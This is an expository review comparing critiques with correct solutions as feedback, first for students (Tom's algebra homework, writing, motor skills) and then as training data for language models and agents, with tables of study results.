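Metcalfe and colleagues therefore analyzed videos of the lessons second by second. They recorded whether the teacher was lecturing or interacting with the students, and whether the topic was why an error occurred or how to get the right answer. They then estimated how learning varied with the time teachers spent on each student's errors in these ways.

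| What the teacher did | Estimated change in learning per hour |
|---|---|
| Discussed with students why the error happened | +17% |
| Discussed with students how to get the right answer | −2% (could be chance) |
| Lectured on why the error happened | −32% |
| Lectured on how to get the right answer | −16% |

Only interactive discussion of why errors happened was associated with more learning. Teachers who used discussion to lead students to the right answer saw no such gain, so this is the most direct support so far for critique over correction. But it applies to critique in conversation. A written note like the one on Tom's homework is more like a lecture, because he can't reply to it.

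In this exploratory analysis, the researchers looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction they had made in advance. They also observed how the teachers taught and did not assign them a style, so the two teachers who used the most interactive discussion may simply have been better teachers.

Metcalfe and colleagues reply that better teachers should also have done better with explicit instruction, and that their interactive discussions of correct answers should have helped too. These are fair points, but a teacher can be average at planned lessons and excellent at discussing mistakes. Teachers may also resort to lecturing when a class is struggling, which would make lectures look harmful. The error-focused lessons lasted only three hours altogether, so few students can have spent a full hour discussing their own mistakes. The 17% per hour figure is therefore probably an extrapolation.

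The researchers say that four teachers are too few and that a study needs to vary teaching style deliberately. Until then, the finding is a hypothesis worth testing, and perhaps a reason for teachers to try asking "Why did you do that?" before showing the correction.

### Model texts and corrected drafts

Most research on worked examples uses problems with a definite method and answer. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, notes that most readers probably associate worked examples first with mathematics or physics. Writing is different because two students can write equally good letters without sharing a sentence, so a teacher can show them a good letter but not the correct version of their own.

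Researchers in second-language teaching call such an example a model text. Coyle and Cánovas Guirao (2019), in *Learning to Write in a Second Language*, describe it as a complete, well-written text that suits the task and the learners' level but does not refer to what they wrote. A corrected draft, by contrast, gives learners the right form of the words they got wrong. Comparing the two therefore tests a general example against feedback on an individual attempt, although the corrected draft also contains the solution to each error.

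Coyle and Roca de Larios (2013), in *Exploring the Role Played by Error Correction and Models*, asked 11- and 12-year-olds learning English to write a text in pairs. The children then compared their text with either corrections or a model text, and rewrote it. Both groups mainly picked up vocabulary, but the children who saw corrections noticed more grammar, and their revised texts were more acceptable and easier to understand.

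This advantage matters if the aim is a better draft, but it is weaker evidence of learning, because a child can improve the draft by copying the corrections.

Hamano-Bunce (2025), in *The effects of direct written corrective feedback and comparator texts*, also tested new writing. One group received corrections on a draft, another received model texts, and a third received neither. All three groups revised their drafts and later wrote new texts. Both kinds of feedback made the revisions more accurate. Corrections also led students to use more subordinate clauses in their revisions, while model texts led them to use more complex vocabulary.

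When students wrote new texts on the same topic in a different genre, the significant gain in accuracy came from having seen model texts. One explanation is that a model text contains many correct phrases about the topic that students can reuse, whereas corrections cover only what they tried to say the first time. If so, the benefit might shrink or disappear on a new topic.

Corrections can carry over to new writing too. *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* reports that students who received feedback on their errors wrote more accurately than a control group one and four weeks later. Only students whose teachers supplied the correct forms made fewer grammatical errors in new texts. Indirect feedback, which pointed out errors and left students to correct them, helped most with other kinds of errors.

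The studies differ in the learners' age and in what they had to write, and more than one kind of feedback helped, so a simple rule that corrections improve the current draft while models improve later writing seems unjustified. A teacher who wants to improve a particular essay should probably correct it. The evidence gives some reason to show students a model as well to improve their future essays, particularly if they will write about the same topic again.

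### Separating the critique from the solution

In most of these experiments, students who received feedback on their errors also received the right answer. Some researchers have come closer to separating the two.

Shintani, Ellis and Suzuki (2014), in *Effects of written feedback and revision on learners' accuracy*, corrected some Japanese university students' English errors and gave others a grammar explanation addressed to the whole class. Both helped students use the hypothetical conditional in new writing ("If I had known, I would have come"), but neither helped them use *a* and *an*. The benefit of corrections for the conditional lasted longer, which suggests that seeing the correct form matters. However, the explanation was the same for everyone, so it was not a critique of any student's own attempt.

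Manson and Ayres (2019), in *Investigating how errors should be flagged and worked examples structured*, kept the solution the same and varied what students learned about their mistakes. They gave Australian eighth graders a test on linear equations and returned it the next day. In one experiment, two groups saw the full correct solution beside their own and then solved a similar problem. For one of these groups, the researchers also put a red cross at the end of each line with an error. For example, a student solving 5x − 8 = 27 who wrote 5x = 45 instead of 5x = 35 would have seen a cross at the end of that line.

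The red crosses made no significant difference, and the group without them scored slightly higher. Perhaps students can find their own mistakes when they have a correct solution next to them. However, each group had only 12 students, so the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Unlike a critique, a red cross also doesn't explain why a line is wrong.

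A better experiment would need the four groups described earlier, including one that gets a critique without the solution. Writing such a critique is harder than it looks, as the note on Tom's homework shows. His teacher could instead ask him to put y = 0 into both 5(y + 1) and 5y + 1. He would get 5 and 1, which would show him that his line is wrong, but he would still have to work out how to fix it.

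Giving the other students another worked example while Tom reads his note would be fairer than making them wait. In the chemistry experiment, students could study about three examples in the time it took to solve one tutored problem, so a critique has to be more useful than the examples it replaces. To follow up on Metcalfe's findings, some students should also discuss their errors with a teacher while others read the same explanation.

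The final test should come weeks later and include new problems. The experiment would also need many more students than most of the experiments above had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.136, researchers would need about 850 students in each group. A pretest that correlates at 0.7 with the final test would reduce this to about 430. Few schools have that many students learning the same topic at once, but a widely used online tutor might.

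## How specific feedback should be

Hattie and Timperley hold that feedback helps by giving learners information, which is a reason to make it detailed. But Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied how people learn movements, worried in the 1980s that learners who are told exactly what to do after every attempt would do well only until the feedback stopped. Jodi Goodman and Robert Wood later tested a version of this idea in experiments on training.

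### Five comments on one wrong answer

Tom got y = 4 instead of y = 3 because of his second line, 5y + 1 = 3y + 1 + 8. His teacher could write any of these comments:

| Comment | What Tom still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Wrong." | Where the mistake is, why it is one, what to write instead, and the answer |
| "Wrong. The answer is y = 3." | Where the mistake is, why it is one, and what to write instead |
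| "Your second line is wrong." | Why it is wrong, what to write instead, and the answer |
| "In your second line, you multiplied the y in each bracket but not the 1." | What to write instead, and the answer |
| Mandy's full solution | Where his own solution goes wrong, and why |

Researchers call the first comment *knowledge of response* and the second *knowledge of correct response*. They usually call a comment *elaborated feedback* if it includes more, such as an explanation of the mistake.

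The comments get more detailed down the table, but each doesn't simply add to the last. Tom can know the correct answer without knowing which line to fix, or the reverse. Mandy's solution contains every correct line but no explanation of Tom's mistake. Two research teams comparing "more specific" with "less specific" feedback can therefore be testing quite different things.

How much Tom learns from a comment also depends on what he already knows. Suppose he reads only "Wrong" and substitutes y = 4 back into his work. In the original equation, the left side comes to 25 and the right side to 23. In his second line, both sides come to 21, and they agree in every later line. So he must have gone wrong between the first line and the second. He has found the mistake himself and can now think about what happened to the brackets. A classmate who doesn't know this check would learn very little from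 the same comment.

### Why feedback sometimes hurts

The average effect of 0.38 that Hattie and Timperley cite comes from Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), which combined 131 studies with more than 12,000 participants. About a third of the effects were negative.

Some of those negative results must be due to chance, since a small study of a helpful method will occasionally come out negative, but chance can't explain why a third of all the comparisons did. The studies had about 90 participants on average. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.38, only about 3% of comparisons of that size would come out below zero, and only about 12% would with 40 participants. Some kinds of feedback, in some situations, probably do make people perform worse.

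Kluger and DeNisi explain this by where feedback directs attention. They distinguish three levels: learning the details of the task, motivation to do it, and concerns beyond it, including how people see themselves. If Tom reads "The 5 multiplies the 1 as well", he thinks about brackets. If he reads "You're still short of your target", he thinks about trying harder. If he reads "Everyone else got this right", he thinks about himself, which leaves less attention for algebra. Across the studies, feedback was less effective the closer it brought people's attention to themselves.

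A comment can be precise and still have this problem. "You scored 41%, which puts you 24th out of 26" gives three exact numbers but no information about the algebra. On this theory, a teacher should care more about whether the detail in a comment concerns the task than about how much detail there is.

The theory rests on comparisons between studies, and Kluger and DeNisi acknowledge that the results depended on task features that researchers did not yet understand well.

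### More information, larger effects

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 educational studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. One of these was an effect of 11.98 for a single study, reported in an earlier analysis of music as a reward for learning, which Wisniewski and colleagues could not reproduce from the published results. Hattie had earlier estimated the effect of feedback in general at 0.79, but he did so by averaging existing meta-analyses, so the same study could count more than once.

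In this set, 17% of the effects were negative, about half the share that Kluger and DeNisi found. One possible reason is that Wisniewski and colleagues included only studies from education.

They could sort about a third of the effects by type of feedback:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
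| Corrective (right or wrong, and the correct answer) | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

An effect of 0.99 puts the average student with high-information feedback ahead of about 84% of students without it. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that students benefit greatly when feedback helps them understand their mistakes, why they made them and how to avoid them next time.

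The 0.99 is weaker support for critique than it sounds, because high-information feedback is not quite the same as the fourth comment in Tom's table. Under their coding rules, feedback counted as high-information if it had everything in corrective feedback and also addressed how students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that high-information feedback only sometimes addresses this monitoring. They also coded the studies from their abstracts, which often leave out what the teacher told the students. And since high-information feedback includes the correct answer by definition, the 0.99 can't show what an explanation would achieve without the answer.

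The three averages also come from different studies, and differences in study design may have raised the highest one. When a study tests the same students before and after feedback, anything else they learn in the meantime counts as an effect of the feedback, so these studies had a higher average effect (0.63) than studies with a control group (0.42). But even if none of the high-information studies had a control group and all the corrective ones did, that difference of 0.21 would explain less than half of the 0.53 gap between the two groups.

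Publication bias probably inflates the numbers too. Effects from journal articles averaged 0.49, compared with 0.36 for dissertations, and only the journal articles showed the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Half of the effects also date from 1985 or earlier, so many of the classrooms and teaching machines behind the average no longer exist. Richer feedback probably helps more than rewards or a bare correction, but I would not expect adding explanations to improve students' results by anything like a full standard deviation.

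The results for motivation fit Kluger and DeNisi's theory. Feedback had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33), and 21% of those effects were negative. Rewards and punishments that carried little information produced 86% of those negative effects.

### Explanations and new questions

We can examine the first two comments in Tom's table more closely using research on reading. In *Supporting learning from text*, Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019) combined 104 comparisons between people who read a text with feedback and people who read one without. The 6,124 readers ranged from primary school children to university students, and the feedback was usually on their answers to questions about the text. The average effect of feedback was 0.35.

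When readers got feedback after finishing the text, the correct answer and elaborated feedback both helped more than "right" or "wrong" alone. Feedback during reading helped less, and its type made no difference. Cognitive load theory could explain this. A person in the middle of a text is still working out how its parts fit together, and has to interrupt that to deal with a question and then a comment, which may leave little attention for a long explanation.

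However, the results for the two timings mostly come from different studies. Swart and colleagues found only one experiment that compared them directly, and in it the students who got feedback during reading did better. The experiment had only ten students in each group, so it is weak evidence against the average, but it is a reason not to treat the timing result as settled.

Several recent experiments found no difference between simple and elaborate feedback on texts, which is surprising if feedback works by providing information. Swart and colleagues describe a likely reason, found by Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2013), who gave some students the correct answers and others an explanation as well. The two groups did equally well on later questions about definitions, but the students who had received explanations did better on questions that required inferences from the text.

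The same should be true of Tom. If next week's test contains exactly the same equation, "The answer is y = 3" is all he needs. If it contains 4(y + 2) = 2(y + 2) + 6, he can use the explanation about brackets but not the old answer. Most mathematics tests contain new equations, so explanations ought to matter more in them than in a vocabulary test. An experimenter who tests only the practised questions is likely to miss the benefit of explanations.

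### Better practice, but no lasting lead

Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004), in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, gave people more or less specific feedback while they practised a task, then tested them later and on a modified version of it. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the advantage did not last or carry over to the modified task. People who got more specific feedback also tried fewer ways of doing the task.

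Goodman and colleagues suggest that people with more and less specific feedback may have learned in different but equally useful ways. They don't conclude that vague feedback is better. The experiment is therefore evidence against judging feedback by how well people do while receiving it, but only weak evidence for withholding detail.

In *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, Goodman and Wood later found that the effect of specificity depended on which part of the task people had to learn, partly because feedback changed which situations they encountered in practice. Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011) found that trainees given less specific feedback faced more of the difficult parts of the task and did more deliberate reasoning about it.

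Suppose a computer tutor flags each of Tom's mistakes as soon as he types it and tells him what to write. He will finish every equation with the right answer. But he will never reach y = 4, put it back into the equation, find that 25 doesn't equal 23, and have to work out where he went wrong. He gets a lot of practice at solving equations but never practices noticing that a solution has failed, which he will also need to do on a test without the tutor.

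This explanation is plausible but harder to establish than the effect on practice. Experimenters control how specific the feedback is, but trainees' choices also affect how much difficulty they run into. Trainees who explore a lot may learn more for other reasons, such as greater interest in the task.

### Learning a movement with a score after every attempt

The idea that people become dependent on feedback comes largely from experiments on movement. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed this research and found that almost all of it had measured performance during practice, while people were still getting feedback. In these measurements, more feedback and more precise feedback nearly always looked better.

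Schmidt and Bjork (1992) suggest that one reason researchers had stopped asking whether those gains lasted is that, from the late 1950s, psychologists increasingly thought of the mind as a computer. Older theories distinguished learning from performance, but an ordinary computer's memory has nothing that corresponds to this distinction.

*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes a surprising result from the few studies that included a later test. In two of them, some people learned their score after every attempt at a simple movement, and others after only one attempt in ten. Those with less frequent feedback were less accurate during practice but much more accurate on a later day, when nobody got feedback.

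Schmidt and Shapiro point out a serious flaw in these studies. Everyone received feedback exactly ten times, so a person who got feedback on every attempt made 10 attempts, while a person who got it on one in ten made 100. The second person may have done better later simply because they practiced more.

Schmidt and Shapiro therefore ran a new experiment with 48 students in Los Angeles. The students had to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups made 102 attempts each. One heard their time after every attempt, and the other after every third. A third group made only 34 attempts, with feedback on all of them. Feedback on every attempt again led to smaller errors during practice. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the two groups with 102 attempts did about equally well. After two days, the group that had heard their time after every third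 attempt had slightly smaller errors than the group that had heard it after every one, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

With only 16 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Schmidt and Shapiro still concluded from their experiments together that people can come to rely too much on feedback. A student who hears "610 milliseconds" knows to go faster next time and doesn't have to judge the speed by feel. Without the number, the student hasn't practised noticing a slow attempt. The US Army paid for this research and was concerned about soldiers who shoot well on a range that reports every hit but then have to shoot through smoke and dust.

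This became known as the guidance hypothesis. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that feedback helps learning when people use it to reduce their errors and harms learning when they rely on it.

### Does the reversal hold up?

The evidence for the guidance hypothesis is much weaker than textbooks suggest when they present it as an established principle. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback frequency, either during practice or afterwards, and no sign of a reversal between practice and a delayed test. They also estimated that the studies were far too small.

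A preregistered analysis of the same field, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covers 37 studies with 1,145 people. It reports an advantage for less frequent feedback of 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on tests about a day later. The advantage is larger on the later tests, as Schmidt predicted, but the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). From those figures, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about 0.26 to an increase of about 0.56.

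These analyses show that after decades of experiments, nobody knows whether the guidance hypothesis is true. An experiment would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, but these studies had an average of 31 people in total. Many papers also didn't report enough data to be included in the analyses.

Some individual experiments, however, found that more frequent feedback improved learning. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex movement for two days and took a test without feedback on the third. Those who had received feedback on every attempt clearly outperformed those who had received none, and those with feedback on half their attempts scored in between. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned to coordinate the joints of an arm while sounds indicated how well they were doing.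 When later tested without the sounds, those who had heard them on every attempt reproduced the movement more accurately than those who had heard them on half.

In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, four groups practised a balance task with feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of their attempts, and only the 67% group improved significantly. The researchers interpret this as support for the guidance hypothesis. But a significant improvement in only one group doesn't show that it differed from the others, and the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why the 33% group didn't improve.

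These experiments also differ from Tom's homework because they mostly varied how often people got feedback, not how much detail it contained. A teacher who writes a full explanation under one equation in three gives infrequent but very specific feedback. If people do become dependent on frequent scores, they might also become dependent on detailed comments. That is an argument by analogy, and the experiments by Goodman and colleagues test that possibility more directly.

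### Matching the detail to the learner

The findings of Goodman and colleagues and Wisniewski and colleagues could both be right, because the researchers were often measuring different things. Goodman and colleagues found that the advantage of specific feedback disappeared when they looked beyond practice. Wisniewski and colleagues did not sort their studies by how long after the feedback the test took place, so their analysis doesn't show how much of the 0.99 would remain after a month.

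More informative feedback doesn't always lose its benefit on a delayed test, however. In the Luganda experiment, where the feedback contained the translation people had to remember, the benefit was still there a week later. Feedback on timing instead tells learners how good an attempt was, which they will later have to judge alone. I suspect this difference matters more than a comment's length, so specific feedback should be safe when it supplies knowledge but risky when it replaces a judgment that the learner needs to practise.

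The same person may need a lot of detail for one part of a skill and little for another. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* describes earlier studies suggesting that less frequent feedback helps people learn the general pattern of a movement but makes them worse at its exact settings, such as its speed. Similarly, Goodman and Wood found that the best level of detail depends on what people have to learn.

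Prior knowledge probably matters too, though few of these studies tested it directly. Tom can use "Wrong" if he knows how to check his answer, and "Your second line is wrong" if he knows how brackets work. If he knows neither, he needs the explanation or the full solution, and leaving him to explore would mostly frustrate him. The study of complex movements fits this, since its conclusion in favor of frequent feedback applies only until learners reach a certain level of expertise. This would be the same pattern as expertise reversal, with comments in place of worked examples.

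The remaining difference is whether the feedback prevents mistakes or follows them. By the time a teacher writes a detailed note on Tom's finished homework, he has already made the mistake and had a chance to notice it. Metcalfe's students likewise took whole tests before their teachers discussed any errors. A tutor that steps in at every line takes away the student's chance to notice mistakes. But the harm may be small, since immediate correction did not lower final scores in the programming study that Shute reports.

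A teacher who isn't sure how much Tom knows can start with a little help and add more. She could first tell him his answer is wrong and ask him to put it back into the equation. If he is stuck, she could point to the second line, then explain the brackets, and finally show him Mandy's solution. Many computer tutors order their hints this way. This approach depends on students trying again before they ask for the next hint, which McLaren's chemistry tutor did not require.

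## Training language models on critiques or on correct solutions

Developers of language models can run comparisons that schools can't. They can train a model twice from the same starting weights, once on critiques and once on correct solutions, using tens of thousands of examples.

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces training on comments to dialogue systems from 2016, which answered questions better after training to predict what a teacher would say about their answers. In 2023, other researchers had models revise their answers after reading feedback, then trained the models on selected revisions. Direct comparisons between training on critiques and training on correct solutions are more recent, and most use models with 1 to 31 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

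### What the model has to write

Suppose a model makes Tom's mistake with the brackets, and a stronger model writes the same note his teacher did. Developers can use the note in three ways.

| Use of the critique | The model reads | The model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Write the critique | The equation and the wrong attempt | The note |
| Write the revised answer | The equation | A correct solution that a model wrote after reading the note |
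| Write both | The equation, the wrong attempt, and a line saying that it is wrong | The note, then the correction |

Call the equation x, the attempt y, the critique c and the revised answer r. Training then minimizes one of these penalties:

- −log P(c | x, y) for the critique
- −log P(r | x) for the revised answer
- −log P(c, r | x, y) for both

Everything to the right of the bar, including the wrong attempt, is context and adds nothing to the penalty.

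A user who types in an equation wants a solution, but a model trained to write critiques has only practiced commenting on solutions. It can still get better at solving equations because it uses the same weights for both tasks. One likely reason is that critiques contain correct algebra, so a note that includes "5(y + 1) is 5y + 5" partly demonstrates how to solve the equation. Light and colleagues also suggest that to predict the note, the model has to process Tom's second line in a way that reveals the error, and training adjusts the weights that do this processing.

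### Fifty thousand critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) made a strong early claim for training on critiques. They appealed to human learning, writing that people "do not merely replicate provided answers but analyze, critique, and refine them". They took 50,000 questions, mostly about mathematics, with answers of mixed quality from educational websites. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a critique of each answer, trained models to write those critiques, and then tested the models on answering questions.

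The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for mathematics.

| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |
| Shorter critiques by GPT-4o | 55.2 |
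| Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |

A model trained on GPT-4o's critiques scored 6.7 points higher than one trained on GPT-4o's solutions. This is the important comparison because GPT-4o wrote both sets of training data. For two other models, training on the critiques beat training on the best set of solutions by 3.5 and 10.4 points.

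Critiques tend to be longer than solutions, so training on them might work better because it gives the model more text to learn from. When Wang and colleagues used only critiques about as long as the solutions, most of the advantage remained. The average gap of 6.7 points depends partly on one test, Minerva-Math, where the gap was 16.6 points. Without that test, the average would be 4.7 points.

It is less clear that the model learned from mistakes. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so most of the critiques in the training data confirmed the answer. Wang and colleagues did not report separate results for critiques of right and wrong answers. Training on critiques of the model's own errors worked slightly worse than training on critiques of other people's answers. The researchers also inspected 50 critiques and found inaccuracies, such as a missed error, in about a fifth of them.

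Adding good solutions to the critiques didn't help either. A model trained on a mix of 50,000 critiques and 50,000 solutions from another collection scored 54.8%, lower than one trained on the critiques alone. A model trained on only the solutions scored 49.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training may conflict.

### The same method on other models

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, used Critique Fine-Tuning as a baseline for their method and got a different ranking. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, on 100,000 questions from the same collection. A larger Llama model wrote both the critiques and the solutions.

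| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 29.9 |
| The larger model's solutions | 43.7 | 31.9 |
| The larger model's critiques | 41.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques from Wang and colleagues | 43.5 | 36.4 |

In mathematics, training on the critiques was barely better than no training, and training on the solutions did better. Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to make an old one perform as well as it can. Even the original GPT-4o critiques only matched the solutions in mathematics, although they did much better in general reasoning.

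Training on critiques also made the model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows requests about things like format, fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues had found a small improvement on the same test, but they started from a model without instruction training, which had less of this ability to lose. A model trained to write critiques may well keep writing them when a user wants something else.

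Kapusuzoglu and colleagues avoid this by making the improved answer the target. During training, the model reads the question x, its own attempt y and the critique c, and learns to write the answer r, which a larger model produced after seeing all three. The penalty is −log P(r | x, y, c), so the critique is only context. At test time, the model gets only the question. This method beat Critique Fine-Tuning by 5.4 points in mathematics without the loss in instruction following. The result is a little surprising because the model never practices without the critique.

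Qwen's mathematics models may also be unusually easy to improve. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 600 critiques of solutions to a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail. Its average score on six tests rose from 27.3% to 42.2%. Training it instead on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the average to 22.9%. The same seven commercial models wrote both the critiques and the solutions, so better teacher models can't explain the gap.

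One problem about a sail is too little to teach that much mathematics, so the critiques probably brought out abilities the model already had, as the title suggests. The paper mentions earlier work in which even random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics models but not models from other families. The correct solutions were also a weak baseline, since training on them made the model worse than no training. On a small Llama model, critiques of the same problem raised the average by only 4.2 points.

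The most useful check uses no stronger teacher. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had models critique their own answers to mathematics problems, then trained them only on critiques that correctly judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of the models' own correct solutions.

| Model | Before training (%) | Own correct solutions (%) | Own critiques (%) |
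|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques worked better than training on correct solutions for all four models, but by only 1.5 points on average. The smaller gap may not be entirely due to the missing teacher, because these models already wrote long reasoning traces and may have had less room to improve. As Light and colleagues point out, the critiques could also contain new derivations and final answers. Some of this advantage may therefore come from solutions too.

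### Critiques for agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by looking up a booking, asking the customer a question and then changing the flight. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest comparison of critiques, corrections and demonstrations for agents. Its method is called Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT).

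They used simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, and WebShop, an imitation online store where the agent has to buy an item that fits a request. Each model attempted the training tasks, and then an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step. For each wrong step, it wrote a critique and the action the agent should have taken. The expert had an answer key with the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions.

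Suppose the agent cancels a ticket without checking whether the fare is refundable. The corrected action is to look up the fare. The critique might say that the airline's policy requires an agent to check this before cancelling. Zeng and colleagues trained models on these texts in four ways:

- In ordinary action distillation, they removed the mistake and made the corrected action the target.
- In the correction-only version, they left the mistake in the context, added a message saying that it was wrong, and made the corrected action the target.
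- In the critique-only version, they kept the same context but made the critique the target.
- In full CAFT, the target was the critique followed by the corrected action.

All four also trained the model, with a tenth of the weight, to repeat the steps the expert had judged correct. The agents received no comments at test time. The table shows the percentage of new tasks they completed.

| Model | Before training | Full CAFT | Critique only | Correction only | Action distillation |
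|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer service** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| **WebShop** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
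| Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point margin on WebShop, the average is 5.6.

The comparison between critique only and correction only is cleaner, because the context and the expert's knowledge are the same and only the target differs. Training on critiques scored 5.0 points higher on average, or 3.1 points higher if Nemotron's WebShop result is excluded. Some of the gaps are small for tests with 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests, but critiques scored higher in every comparison. This is good evidence that an explanation can be a better training target than the corrected action alone. It doesn't show that a model benefits from training on why it was wrong without what to do instead, since a critique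 like the one about refundable fares implies the right action.

Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller models on demonstrations, which were the expert's own attempts at whole tasks.

| Model and test | Demonstrations | Full CAFT | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, customer service | 50.4 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, customer service | 53.8 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, customer service | 53.3 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
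| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 19.1 | 65.3 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 16.4 | 62.6 | not tested |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 15.0 | 58.9 | not tested |

In customer service, demonstrations beat CAFT for two of the three models, and the mixture worked best for the same two. On WebShop, training on demonstrations made every model worse. The agents kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops.

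The same expert's demonstrations worked well in one setting and very badly in the other, so a developer can't tell from how good the expert is whether demonstrations will work. The mixed results also disagree with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that adding solutions to critiques only lowered the score.

Repeating the whole CAFT procedure raised the scores of all four models on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. In customer service, it raised the scores of the two small Gemma models but lowered those of the other two. In a further test with Nemotron, the model that started reinforcement learning from CAFT finished about 5 points ahead on new tasks of the one that started from demonstrations. Starting from demonstrations gave better results on the training tasks than starting with neither, but no better results on new ones.

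### Better first attempts

A model's second attempt is often better if it reads a critique of its first, but users want a good first answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critiques during training can provide one. Llama 3.1 8B answered a question, read a critique from a model about 30 times its size, and answered again.

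They initially rewarded the model for correct answers on both attempts. This improved its second attempts, but its first attempts were usually no better than after ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques. The model had practiced using a critique that it wouldn't get in the test. There is a somewhat similar worry that people come to depend on feedback.

They then tried two ways to improve the first attempt. One was self-distillation, which trains the model to be more likely to produce the revised answer when given only the question. The size of the change depends on how much better the revision scored than the average first attempt.

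Two of the eight attempts at Tom's equation in the first section were correct. If all eight are correct after a critique, comparing each revision's score with the average score of the revisions gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. Comparing it with the average score of the first attempts gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training makes all eight revisions more probable.

The other way was feedback modeling, which keeps the rewards for both attempts and adds a penalty, −log P(c | x, y), for failing to predict the critique. This penalty is the Critique Fine-Tuning objective, used here alongside reinforcement learning. The table shows how often first attempts were correct.

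| Task | Before training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Rewards on both attempts (%) | Self-distillation (%) | Feedback modeling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

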